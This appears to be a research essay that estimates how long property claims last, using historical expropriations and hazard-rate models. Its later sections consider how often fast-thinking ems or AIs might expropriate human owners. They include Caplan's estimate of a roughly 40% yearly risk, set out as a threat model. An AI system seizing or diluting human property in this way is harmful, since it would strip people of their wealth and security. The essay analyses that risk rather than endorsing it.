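Some of the history in the interview needs correcting. Guive repeats the claim that the Tasmanians may have lost the ability to make fire. He acknowledges that this is disputed, and many scholars now doubt it. He also calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", apart from a small population of mixed descent. But thousands of Tasmanians identify as Aboriginal today, many descended from women who lived with seal hunters, and the state began returning small areas of land to the community in 1995. The main point still holds, since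 the original owners lost almost all their land within about 30 years.

The Cherokee case is a better test of whether shared institutions protect a weaker people. The Cherokee had adopted American farming methods and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority to govern their land. President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce that principle. A small Cherokee faction signed away the territory in 1835 for $5 million. The army forced out most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and thousands died.

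Guive argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because tribes further west learned not to trust the United States. That distrust seems to have hurt the United States less than he suggests. The government ratified well over a hundred more treaties with Native nations after 1830, including the one at Fort Laramie. Its reputation for breaking promises did not prevent these agreements, because many of those nations had little choice.

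### How Māori claims regained force

In 1840 the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which guaranteed Māori possession of their lands. Māori then outnumbered Europeans in New Zealand by about 40 to one. By 1920 they owned about 7% of the country, having lost an average of 3.3% of their remaining land each year. The government had confiscated some of the land after the wars of the 1860s and bought much of the rest, often by pressuring the owners to sell. A special court also converted communal land into individual shares, which buyers could acquire one at a time. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity".

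Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the treaty, and ten years later let it examine events back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal stopped the government from transferring state land without safeguards for Māori claims. Negotiated settlements followed, and in 1995 the Waikato-Tainui tribes received land and money worth NZ$170 million for about 1.2 million acres that the Crown had confiscated in the 1860s. By a widely quoted estimate, their losses were worth NZ$12 billion, so they recovered about 1.4%. The agreement also entitled them to further payments if later settlements with other tribes exceeded a fixed total.

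Māori had protested about the treaty for more than a century and had held seats in Parliament since 1867, but neither had stopped the loss of their land. By the 1970s they had a large urban protest movement and a more sympathetic public. The written treaty gave them a specific promise to enforce once judges and politicians were willing to listen. As with the Black Hills, the legal claim lasted much longer than control of the land.

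### Rich minorities with few allies

Germany's Jews had been equal citizens for more than 60 years when the Nazis took power in 1933. They made up less than 1% of the population and owned roughly 100,000 businesses. By April 1938, boycotts and threats had forced the owners of about 60% of these businesses to close them or sell them, usually for far less than they were worth.

The government then made Jews register all wealth above 5,000 marks. After the pogrom of November 1938, it used the register to collect first 20% and later 25% of each declared fortune. Emigrants paid another tax of 25% and lost most of what remained when they exchanged their marks. Under a decree of November 1941, the state took whatever Jews left behind when they emigrated or when it deported them. It murdered most of those who had not escaped. West Germany later returned some property and paid compensation for some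 of the rest.

Taking the property had a measurable economic cost. Economists who compared large German companies found that those that had lost Jewish managers suffered a lasting fall in share prices, dividends and profitability. They estimated the total loss of market value at about 1.8% of Germany's annual national income. The regime continued even though it had plenty of time to notice this damage.

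Uganda depended even more on the minority it expelled. Its tens of thousands of Asians ran much of the country's trade and industry. In 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave. His government handed out more than 5,600 of their businesses and farms, many to soldiers and supporters. By 1979 manufacturing output had fallen by about two-thirds, though Amin's violence and mismanagement would have caused serious damage even without the expulsion. Uganda passed a law in 1982 to let the owners reclaim their property, and many did in the 1990s.

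In both countries, the people who received the businesses gained immediately, while the costs were spread across the economy. A warning that seizure will make the country poorer may therefore have little effect on the people making the decision.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often such owners lose their property, because historians remember the cases that ended in loss. India's Parsis and Thailand's ethnic Chinese have also been unusually prosperous minorities, but most of them have kept their property.

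### British landowners after 1880

British landowners fell from a much stronger position. In the 1870s, estates of more than 1,000 acres covered over half of England, and their owners dominated both houses of Parliament. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. The price of wheat roughly halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by about a quarter. Meanwhile, industry and finance were creating larger fortunes. Landowners made up more than half of Britain's millionaires until about 1880, but only between a quarter and a third by 1914.

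Parliament also taxed inheritance more heavily. The top rate of estate duty was 8% in 1894, 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. An estate that paid 40% once every 30 years would lose as much as one that shrank by 1.7% a year. At 80%, the equivalent is 5.4% a year. A single payment at the highest rate was enough for an estate to fail the partial-loss test, but many families avoided the tax by giving property to their heirs early.

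Owners responded by selling. Nairn, in *Landed England*, cites the historian F. M. L. Thompson's estimate that as much as a quarter of England changed hands within a few years of the First World War. Later historians have argued for a much lower figure. The change is clearer over a longer period. In England and Wales, farmers owned about 11% of the farmland they worked in 1914 and about 36% in 1927. Most buyers were sitting tenants. The sellers received a market price, so the sales don't count as losses, and a family that bought shares with the money may have done better than one that kept its land.

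That helps to explain why two accounts of what happened next differ. London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of David Cannadine's history, says that most landed families have "certainly gone or nearly gone", although a handful of the richest did better. Yet probate records, which value people's property when they die, show that hereditary peers remained rich on average and that their wealth began to fall only between the world wars. The first account is mainly about families' ownership of great estates, while the second is about their wealth.

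Other rich people's share of wealth also fell. The richest 1% held about 73% of English wealth in the 1890s and 20% by 2016, so their share shrank by roughly 1% a year. Some of the landowners' relative decline was therefore part of a general fall in inequality.

Nobody confiscated the estates wholesale, even after landowners lost control of Parliament. Many of the people who replaced them in power owned property too, and some had bought country houses. Nairn argues that the middle class had accepted the landowners' political and cultural leadership as a condition of its own existence. Governments could also take much of the wealth through heavy taxes without challenging anyone's title.

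### Why pensioners mostly get paid

A state pension is a weaker legal claim than a land title. In most countries the government pays it from current workers' taxes, and a legislature can change the amount. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security, the American state pension. It allowed the government to stop paying a man it had deported for having been a Communist, although he had contributed for 19 years.

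Yet Social Security has paid retired workers every month since 1940. Germany's public pensions, which date from an 1889 law, survived the hyperinflation of 1923. The inflation destroyed most of the system's reserves, but workers kept contributing and the state added money. German charities that had put their endowments in government bonds had no such source of new income.

Governments cut pensions in a crisis. Greece did so repeatedly after 2010, and many pensioners lost more than a fifth of their income. Russia paid pensions months late in the 1990s, after inflation had destroyed people's savings. Social Security's reserves are likely to run out in the early 2030s. Unless Congress acts, taxes would then cover only about three-quarters of promised benefits.

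Several things protect pensioners. They vote, and in the United States about three-quarters of people aged 65 and over did so in 2024, compared with less than half of those aged 18 to 24. Many workers have parents whom they would have to support if the state did not. Nearly all workers also expect to grow old, so they have a selfish reason to keep state pensions going.

British policy gives some idea of how much these protections matter. Between 2016 and 2020 the government froze most working-age benefits but raised the state pension by at least 2.5% a year. Both groups could use the same courts and had the same right to vote. But older people vote more often, and most voters expect to be old while few expect to be poor.

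Pensioners who move abroad can lose much of this protection. Britain does not raise the pensions of people who retire to Canada, Australia and many other countries. Someone who moved to Canada in 2000 on the full basic pension still received £67.50 a week in 2025, compared with £176.45 for someone who had stayed in Britain. Some of these pensioners took the government to court and lost. They had worked and paid contributions like other pensioners. But many had lost the right to vote in Britain, and few British workers expect to retire to a country where the rule applies.

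### Courts, dependence and changing places

The table compares the four groups by their relationship with the people who could take their property.

| Owners | Shared courts? | Did the stronger side depend on them? | Did it expect to change places with them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Rarely at first, and later on the stronger side's terms | Less as settlers grew in number | No | Lost most of their land; some received payments generations later |
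| Jews in Germany, Asians in Uganda | Yes, until the state withdrew its protection | Yes, especially in Uganda | No | Lost nearly everything within a few years |
| British landowners | Yes | Very little | Partly, since rich businessmen bought estates | Kept their titles but lost wealth through taxes and dilution |
| Pensioners | Yes | Not for current work | Yes | Mostly paid, with cuts in crises |

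Economic dependence has been the least reliable protection for owners. Uganda expelled its Asian traders although it needed them, while British workers pay pensions to people whose labour they no longer need. Shared courts worked better, but mainly when the government was willing to obey them. They protected landowners from outright seizure, but they failed the Cherokee even after the Cherokee won in court, and they gave German Jews no protection once the state itself was taking their property.

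Owners fared best where others expected to change places with them, but four groups are too few to isolate the effect of that expectation. Pensioners also have votes and children, and British landowners had money, connections and a chamber of Parliament. Guive doesn't base his argument on retirees, because he thinks some norms about old people are specific to humans.

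## Projecting the rates over a thousand years

The table below collects the main rates from the record. Its column of independent events counts separate causes, not separate claims.

| Claims | Period | Test of loss | Hazard rate per year | Independent events | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash waqfs in Bursa | 1555–1823 | Total loss | 1–1.6% | Hundreds, mostly one waqf at a time | Too low, because the records stop before the state takeovers |
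| Church estates | 581–1856 | Mass seizure | 0.14% | At most 5 | Unclear: omits countries with no seizure, but also earlier losses |
| Large estates in developing countries | 1945–2020 | Seizure without payment | 0.4–0.8% | Up to 37, in clusters | Probably too high for today, since many reforms followed decolonisation |
| Oxford and Cambridge colleges | 13th century–2026 | Total loss | 0.03–0.06% | 1 | Too low, because they are famous for having lasted |
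| English medieval hospitals | About 1250–2026 | Total loss | 0.3–0.4% | Unknown | Too low, because some houses vanished without a record |
| National stock markets | 1900–2025 | Total loss | 0.15% | At most 3 | Unclear: omits small markets of both kinds |
| Government debt to foreigners | 1815–2023 | Full repudiation | 0.06% | About 6 | Too low for a government's own citizens |
| Fixed payments in fairly stable currencies | 1900–2025 | Purchasing power | 2–3% | Not applicable, since every holder loses | Too low, because it leaves out hyperinflation |
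| Land of Native nations in the United States | 1776–2021 | Area | 1.1% | One long process | Too high for owners who can defend themselves |

Rates for different dangers add up. If a charity has a 1% yearly chance of being ruined by its own trustees, and keeping all its money in one stock market adds about 0.15%, its combined yearly risk is about 1.15%.

### Single estimates for everything

Dickens tried to combine the risks to a donor's money into one discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a planner marks down future value. He put the risk of expropriation at no more than 0.05% a year. Among 23 countries with long financial records, he counted two nationwide seizures since 1900, in Russia and China, and weighted them by the size of each market. Without the weighting, the rate is 0.07%. He suggested doubling 0.05% to allow for seizures aimed at particular people, though he suspected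 this was too much.

He put the risk of institutional failure, mainly through drift from the founders' values, at 0.5% a year. Adding the risks of human extinction and of an AI that makes money useless, he arrived at 0.5% to 2.3% a year. The highest figures in his list add up to about 3.75%, so he seems to have used a lower estimate for AI from elsewhere in the essay to get 2.3%. For property claims, the relevant risks are expropriation and institutional failure, which total 0.5% to 0.55% a year.

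Dickens took the 0.5% from Trammell's tentative figure, so it isn't new evidence. Dickens supported it with a similar figure for nations from an undated paper by the researcher Anders Sandberg, *Everything is transitory, for sufficiently large values of "transitory"*. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes a separate set of 41 empires that lasted 220 years on average, which implies a hazard rate of 1/220, or 0.45% a year, close to Sandberg's figure.

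But a property claim can outlive the state that created it. German states still pay the churches for land that princes took under the Holy Roman Empire. Claims can also end while the country survives, as they did when Russia's landlords lost everything. The rate for nations is therefore only loosely related to the rate for property, and the match with Trammell's 0.5% may be a coincidence.

Dickens left out partial seizures because he thought they only lower an investor's average return. A reader objected that two chances of losing half one's assets are about as bad as one chance of losing them all. Dickens replied that the last of one's money matters most. The standard economic model he used treats losing everything as infinitely bad, an assumption he admitted was unrealistic.

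Repeated partial losses matter when estimating how much property survives, since ten losses of half would leave about a thousandth of the original. Market returns include losses that hit every shareholder, but not seizures from one family or one religious group.

### Small differences over ten centuries

Over 1,000 years, every extra 0.23 percentage points in the hazard rate cuts the number of survivors by a factor of ten.

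| Hazard rate per year | Where the rate comes from | Claims left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Dickens's upper figure for expropriation | 61% |
| 0.15% | National stock markets | 22% |
| 0.5% | Trammell on institutions, Sandberg on nations | 0.7% |
| 1% | Bursa's cash waqfs, low estimate | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1.6% | Bursa's cash waqfs, high estimate | 1 in 9 million |
| 4.6% | Gwern's 99% mortality per century | 1 in 10^20 |

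The two estimates for Bursa come from the same registers. They imply that 37% and 20% of claims survive a century, but their projected survival rates over a millennium differ 400-fold. For church estates, the confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.3% lost a year is consistent with anywhere from 61% to 5% surviving a millennium.

### When some claims are sturdier than others

The projections also assume that every claim in a set faces the same danger, which is rarely true. Suppose a country has 1,000 claims. Half are sturdy and face a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, and half are fragile and face 2%. The average rate is 1.025%, which would leave 0.004% of them after 1,000 years, or almost certainly none. In fact about 30% survive:

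S = ½ × e^(−0.5) + ½ × e^(−20) = 0.30

| Years elapsed | Sturdy claims left | Fragile claims left | Hazard rate for the whole set | Claims left if all faced the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.03% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 476 | 68 | 0.29% | 359 |
| 200 | 452 | 9 | 0.09% | 129 |
| 500 | 389 | 0 | 0.05% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 303 | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |

In this example, the failure rate for the set falls because the fragile claims disappear and leave the sturdy ones behind, even though no single claim becomes safer.

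A historian who had data for only the first century would count 544 survivors and calculate a hazard rate of 0.61% a year. Projecting that rate over 1,000 years would give about two survivors instead of 303. The same error probably affects the Bursa projection. If a few waqfs had rich founders and careful trustees, more waqfs would have lasted a thousand years than a constant hazard rate of 1% or 1.6% a year implies, at least if the state had left them alone.

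That condition matters because a set of claims can become sturdier only against dangers it has already faced. Fires and dishonest trustees eliminated the weaker waqfs, but this left the rest no better protected against a government that wanted their income. If the 1,000 claims in the example also faced a 0.15% chance each year that a decree would abolish them all, the average survival rate would fall from 30% to about 7%.

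### Weitzman's argument

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about discount rates. Suppose a planner knows that the right discount rate is constant but not which of several values it has. Weitzman showed that the planner should use a rate that declines over time towards the lowest of those values. At high rates the distant future is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the chance that the rate is low.

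Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that uncertain hazard rates obey the same mathematics. If someone thinks a claim's hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 2%, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is again 30%. Ord also considers a rate that could be anything from zero to a maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of survival is then

S = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

If K is 2% a year, 5% of claims last 1,000 years, compared with 0.005% at a constant rate of 1%. After a long time the effective hazard rate is close to 1/t, so a claim that has lasted 1,000 years has about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. This holds only if the true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. If conquest or revolution sets a minimum of, say, 0.05% a year, the effective rate eventually levels off at that minimum.

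Economists have argued about whether an uncertain discount rate should fall to its lowest possible value or rise to its highest, because averaging present values and averaging future values give opposite answers. This problem doesn't arise with survival, where the only quantity to average is the share of claims that still exist.

But owners face a different risk when all claims share one unknown rate than when the claims are a known mixture. In the mixed country, about 303 of the 1,000 claims survive. If all 1,000 share one unknown rate, either about 607 survive or none do, with equal probability. The average is the same, but in the second case even an owner with a piece of every claim has a 50% chance of ending up with nothing.

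A commenter on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* challenged Gwern's figure of 10^−240 with Weitzman's argument that even a small chance of a very low loss rate outweighs all the scenarios with high ones. Gwern called this purely theoretical modelling that did not address his historical examples. The commenter is right that nobody can be certain enough about the rate to defend a number like 10^−240. But Weitzman's method makes the answer depend almost entirely on the odds given to the lowest rate, which is the hardest to measure, and history offers little help in setting those odds. If there is a 50% chance that the rate is 0.05% a year and a 50% chance that it is 2%, the thousand-year survival rate is 30%. Survival falls to 6% if the lower rate has a 10% chance, and to 0.6% if it has a 1% chance.

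### Whether age protects an institution

Old institutions often look safer than new ones. The "Lindy effect" is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. The writer Nassim Taleb links it to antifragility, the tendency of some things to grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that the effect can occur without such strengthening. A radioactive atom of an unknown type doesn't change as it ages, but the longer it goes without decaying, the more likely it is to be a stable type. Similarly, an institution's long survival can be evidence that it was a durable kind to begin with, and the effect can appear even if each institution grows somewhat more fragile every year.

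If age itself protected institutions, perhaps because they learned from past crises, a new endowment would become safer after surviving its first century. But if old institutions lasted only because they were sturdy from the start, a founder should look for what made them sturdy, such as a useful public role or powerful friends, and should not expect time to help a badly designed endowment.

Studies of states give little support to the idea that age protects. Arbesman (2011), the source of the 41 empires, found that their lifespans fit a constant hazard rate. He suggests that empires must keep adapting to their neighbours and to changing resources to hold their position, which would explain why an old empire was no safer than a young one. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied a much larger set of 324 pre-modern states over five millennia.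 They found instead that the risk of ending rose steeply over a state's first two centuries or so and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

In the larger study, states seem to have become more fragile with age, at least at first. Landowners therefore have reason not to rely on a regime just because it has lasted 150 years. The finding applies less to endowments and companies, which can sometimes move from one state's protection to another's.

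### Has the danger fallen in rich countries?

The commenter who cited Weitzman also wrote that expropriation risks "have declined strikingly, particularly in advanced societies." He thought they could fall much further under a stable world government or an automated legal system. Gwern doubted the decline, citing the Middle East and the danger of nuclear war. Another commenter thought the risk was rising as governments grew and found it harder to pay for what voters expected. None of the three gave figures.

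Dickens provides some evidence for a decline. Russia and China were poor and unstable when they seized private property, so investors could have seen that the risk was higher there. No rich democracy has abolished private ownership of companies since the Second World War. Courts in rich countries still rule against their own governments. In 2023 the Swiss financial regulator wiped out 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds during the bank's rescue. In October 2025 a Swiss court found that the regulator had no legal basis for doing so, and the regulator appealed.

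But this record is too short to prove that the risk has fallen. If 25 rich democracies have each gone 75 years without a total seizure, the record covers 1,875 country-years. At the stock-market rate of 0.15% a year, we would expect 2.8 seizures in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be 6%. Seizures come in waves, so the real chance of a quiet period this long is higher. The list of rich democracies also leaves out countries that dropped off it. Venezuela, for example, was a democracy and one of the richest countries in Latin America in the 1970s, and Hugo Chávez's government later nationalised hundreds of companies.

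Partial losses have continued. In 2012 Greece changed the terms of bonds issued under Greek law, then cut the face value of most of its privately held bonds by more than half. A year later, as part of an international rescue, Cyprus converted nearly half of the uninsured deposits at its largest bank into shares. Hungary took over most of the savings in its private pension funds from 2010. All three countries were European Union members with working courts.

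The treatment of Russia's reserves gives some support to both sides. The EU froze about €210 billion of them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and extended the freeze indefinitely in December 2025. That month, EU leaders also agreed to fund a €90 billion loan to Ukraine by borrowing rather than by using the frozen assets, partly because Belgium, where most of the assets were held, feared legal claims. The owner was a foreign state at war, so the case reveals little about the risk to ordinary investors, but it shows that governments can block access to property for years without taking ownership.

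Outright seizure has probably become rarer in rich countries, though partial losses in a crisis still seem fairly common. Projecting the lower rate over a thousand years also assumes that the decline lasts. If claims were lost at 0.05% a year for nine centuries and at 2% a year for one, only 9% would survive, compared with 61% if the low rate held throughout.

### Spreading claims across countries

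Spreading claims over many countries protects other owners in the same way it protects shareholders. Suppose someone puts equal amounts in 40 countries, each with an independent hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and never moves the money. After 1,000 years, there is a 24% chance that at least one claim survives, compared with 0.7% for an owner who used a single country. The expected share of claims that survive is still 0.7%.

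Spreading works much better if the owner rebalances after each loss, moving money from the surviving claims into new ones so that no country holds more than a fortieth of the fortune. A seizure then takes 2.5% of the fortune and happens about once every five years. Instead of the danger of losing everything, the owner faces a regular loss averaging 0.5% a year, which investment returns can cover if the owner doesn't spend them all.

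Spreading money also adds costs, such as foreign taxes, legal fees and extra managers. If the risk of expropriation at home is only 0.05% a year, these costs could easily exceed the average loss that spreading the money prevents. Dickens cites the investment writer William Bernstein's view that protection against expropriation is probably not worth the price for individuals. But an owner who mainly wants to avoid total ruin might reasonably pay more than the average loss.

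Philanthropists can also rely on other people who share their aims. Dickens gives the example of two such donors, one in France and one in Australia. If France took all private wealth, the Australian could carry on the work, so the pair would lose only half of the money for their shared aims. Having two donors also helps if one has a change of heart, provided the other doesn't change in the same way.

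Spreading a fortune across countries doesn't protect it from a danger that affects them all at once. Sandberg makes a similar point about human extinction in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. A growing number of independent groups can make humanity safer, but may not if disasters strike different places together. For property, the shared danger could be a world war, a legal reform that governments copy from one another, or a new technology that makes old owners powerless everywhere. If an event that would wipe out all claims has a 0.05% chance of occurring each year, even a perfectly spread fortune has only a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

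## Converting human years into the time of fast minds

The projections so far are in calendar years and draw on societies where everyone thought at about the same speed. If most minds in an economy think 1,000 times faster than its human owners, a confiscation that used to happen once in 200 years might still happen that often, or it might happen about every ten weeks. That depends on whether the frequency of each danger is tied to calendar time, to the speed at which the fast minds think, or to the growth of the economy.

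### An era of a year or two

In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the cost of running an em would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, for speeds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He expects the typical em to run at about 1,000 times human speed. The economy might double every month or so, and the era might last only a year or two before something even stranger followed.

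Humans would live far from the em cities, mostly on the income from their investments. Hanson expects their share of the world's wealth to fall while the amount they own grows fast. Their survival would depend mainly on the stability of em civilisation, since a collapse or a big revolution could kill them. It would have to stay stable for up to 2,000 subjective em years, about the time since the early Roman Empire.

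### Where the 40% comes from

Caplan (2016) thought this was far too much to hope for. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%. He did not show his working, but the chance of at least one expropriation in n generations is

1 − 0.995^n

which reaches 39% when n is 100. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year holds 100 generations only if each lasts ten subjective years. With generations of 30 years there are 33, and the chance falls to 15%. Caplan may have had a higher speed in mind, because he wrote that ems experience "millennia" in one human year, and 3,000 years would hold 100 generations of 30 years.

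Em generations could also be much longer than human ones. Hanson describes careers that last a subjective century, and thinks some ems would be most productive when they are several centuries old.

| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 subjective years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 30 | 33 | 15% | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 10% |
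| 300 | 3.3 | 1.7% | 3.3% |

But Caplan's starting figure of 0.5% is low by historical standards. Spread over 30 years, it is 0.017% a year, about an eighth of the 0.14% annual rate for mass seizures of church land. If the church rate applied to each subjective year, humans would face a 75% chance of a mass seizure within one calendar year. Caplan probably assumed too many generations, but he may also have set the risk per generation too low.

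Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the em world, but had not told them not to worry. Even if they survived the em era, he could say little about what would happen afterwards. Caplan answered that his argument implied humans would probably be dead a year into the era. He wanted to know whether that argument was wrong, and if so why, not whether survival was guaranteed.

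Hanson's reply doesn't answer the objection, because the 40% applies only to the first year of the era. Caplan also claims more than his arithmetic supports. A 40% chance is less than even, though it would reach 64% after two years at the same annual rate, and people can lose their property without dying.

Caplan does not expect this outcome. He thinks people would choose docile workers to emulate, so ems would pose no serious threat. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he limits the warning to AIs with human-like psychology. He adds that the risk they pose to humans would probably rise over time, because within a few generations they would develop a separate identity and social network. If so, the first months of the era would be safer than the average for the year suggests.

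*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) makes a similar argument about digital minds of all kinds. If wars, revolutions and expropriations happen as often per subjective year for digital minds as they have per calendar year in human history, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. At a 0.5% chance per subjective year and a speed-up of 1,000, someone with 50 years left to live would face about 250. The paper concludes that human security would then require an extremely stable peace and equally stable economic protections. However, the frequency of these events may not scale with the speed of digital minds.

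### Thoughts, decisions and wars

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that faster thinking would make wars more frequent. He imagines a society as populous as ours whose members think 100 times faster but each make only one decision a century. It would probably have fewer wars than we do, because its members would decide so little each year. Barnett therefore thinks the rate of high-quality decisions matters more than the speed of thought. That rate has already risen with population and economic growth, but he recalls a dataset in which growth did not seem to make wars more frequent. He tentatively concludes that calendar time may be the better measure.

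In the online debate that followed, a critic replied that economic growth has never made anyone think ten times faster. It has added people, who then have to coordinate, and meetings take about as long as they always have. He expected AI's effect to be closer to speeding up time. If we redefined a year as ten trips round the sun, each year would contain ten times as many decisions and wars. He also thought we could learn little from the data, because wars are rare and many other things affect how often they happen.

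Barnett's evidence counts against his own measure. If decisions have multiplied and wars have not, then the number of wars doesn't rise with the total number of decisions either. It may depend more on how quickly a few leaders can form plans, win allies and respond to rivals. Those leaders have always thought at human speed. The history of war therefore gives some reason to believe that adding minds does not multiply upheavals, but almost no evidence about what would happen if the minds in charge sped up.

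### What fast minds can't hurry

Faster planning does not make a truck go faster, which is why there is little room for travel in *The Age of Em*. *Book Review*, Scott Alexander's blog essay on it, calculates that a one-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like 40 days to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Concrete usually takes about 28 days to reach its design strength, which would be about 77 subjective years at that speed.

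Signal delay is a weaker constraint. Hanson calculates that these ems could meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. A message from London to New York and back takes about 70 milliseconds, which would feel like a little over a minute. Ems in the two cities would find conversation tedious, but they could easily plan a revolution through written messages.

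Physical limits protect some kinds of property much better than others. To take a farm from the people living on it, someone has to send a machine or an army, but shares are entries in an electronic register, and whoever controls the register could delete them in well under a second. Physical limits would also delay small machines less. The robot body that feels natural to a typical em would be about two millimetres tall, and parts that small can move back and forth much faster than human limbs.

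### Sorting the causes of loss by clock

| Cause of loss | Clock it mostly follows | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood and earthquake | Calendar | Very little |
| Deaths of human owners, and careless heirs | Calendar | Much longer human lives |
| Armed seizure of land | Calendar for transport, subjective for planning | Forces already in place |
| New ideologies | Subjective | Human control of politics |
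| Legal reinterpretation | Subjective, if fast minds run the courts | Human judges and legislators |
| Turnover of rulers | Subjective, if the rulers are fast minds that age | Rulers who never retire |
| Bad or dishonest management | The manager's | Fast and independent auditors |
| Dilution | Economic doublings | Higher returns for human owners |

Earthquakes happen at the same calendar rate however fast anyone thinks. So do the deaths that divide family estates and trigger inheritance taxes. In a two-year em era, few human owners would die, so careless heirs would hardly matter.

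The spread of new ideologies should be measured in subjective time because it happens through reading, argument and organisation. Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848, and the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land 69 years later. Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through the same process in 25 days. If they also had to persuade human voters or soldiers, that part would still happen at human speed.

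How fast the law changes depends on whether humans or fast AIs staff the courts and legislatures. The Sioux waited 57 years between filing their claim to the Black Hills and winning in the Supreme Court, which is three weeks at 1,000 times human speed. Fast courts could therefore both commit and correct injustices sooner. If humans kept the final decision, the law would change at roughly its present pace, and a four-year term of office would last 4,000 subjective years for the fast minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that many political institutions have rigid schedules and could fall behind as everything else accelerates.

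That delay would protect owners only if fast minds had to wait for the institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At a thousandfold acceleration, people would be awake for one minute a day. Historical loss rates reflect owners' efforts to defend themselves, such as buying an exemption, hiding their wealth or moving it abroad. Human owners with only a minute a day might do worse than those rates suggest, unless they had fast minds working for them.

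How quickly mismanagement ruins a trust depends on how fast its manager thinks. If fast trustees lost trusts at the same rate per subjective year as Bursa's cash waqfs were lost per calendar year, half of the trusts would be gone in 16 to 25 days. Fast auditors could catch the mistakes just as quickly, but a human beneficiary's quarterly report would cover 250 subjective years of decisions.

#### Dilution and the growth of the economy

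Dilution needs a third clock because it depends on the gap between an owner's return and the growth of total wealth. Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. If the em economy doubled every month, it would double 24 times in two years, which would take about 360 years at today's rate. If a human owner's investments doubled nine times for every ten doublings of the economy, after two years the owner would be about 3 million times richer but would have only 19% of their original share of world wealth.

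Spending would hardly reduce that share, because a human who spent 4% of their wealth over a year would give up only a day or two of growth. Inattention would reduce it more, because checking a portfolio once a month in that economy would be like checking it once every 15 years today.

Economic growth would speed up less than thinking. Hanson thinks fast thinking alone would do little for growth, which would come mainly from factories that could make labour as quickly as other capital. In his scenario the economy doubles about every month, which a typical em, thinking 1,000 times faster than a human, would experience as 83 years. Our economy doubles about every 15 years, so an em's world would seem more stable to it than ours does to us. If political upheaval follows economic change rather than thought, it would speed up by a factor of 180 rather than 1,000. A hazard rate of 0.5% a year at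 our pace would then give a half-life of about nine calendar months.

### Splitting one hazard between two clocks

Most owners would face some dangers on the calendar clock and others on the subjective one. If h is the old yearly hazard rate, f is the share of it that follows subjective time, and k is the speed-up, the new hazard rate per calendar year is

H = h(1 − f) + hfk

The table uses a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and a speed-up of 1,000.

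| Share of the hazard on the fast clock | New hazard rate per calendar year | Half-life | Survival over 2 years | Survival over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 139 years | 99% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 69 years | 98% | 61% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 13 years | 90% | 6% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.4 years | 36% | Almost none |
| All | 500% | 7 weeks | Under 0.01% | Almost none |

A rate of 500% means that an owner who immediately replaced each lost claim would expect to lose five a year. If only a thousandth of the historical risk moves to the fast clock, the total risk doubles. Anyone claiming that humans would be about as safe as past owners would therefore have to argue that over 99.9% of the historical risk would stay on the slow clock.

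Political decisions closed the monasteries, broke up the great estates and abolished the Russian and Chinese stock markets. Soldiers and surveyors had to travel to carry out some of those decisions, but the travel usually took months or years, while the gaps between seizures lasted centuries. If fast minds run the government, most of the historical risk to property would therefore apply per year of their time instead of per calendar year, unless they have some reason to behave differently from past rulers. If humans kept control of the law and could enforce it, the share of the risk that speeds up in this way might be close to zero.

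That uncertainty is much larger than the remaining uncertainty in the historical rates. Replacing the 0.5% rate with the church rate of 0.14% makes every half-life in the table 3.6 times as long, but moving 1% of the hazard to the fast clock divides the half-life by 11.

### Faster minds or more of them

The speed-up of 1,000 is a guess, and AI developers could choose to run more minds instead of faster ones. Hanson expects an em's cost to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so the hardware for one em at 1,000 times human speed could instead run about 1,000 ems at human speed. Either way, the ems would do about the same amount of thinking per calendar year. But the fast em could do 1,000 years of thinking in sequence, with each idea building on the last, while each of the slower ems would live through only one year.

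*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same choice for AI systems. Developers can use twice the computing power to run twice as many AI researchers or to let each one do twice as much reasoning in sequence. On early-2025 trends, the number of AI systems the world could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. Two years of that growth would multiply the number by 625 without making any system think faster.

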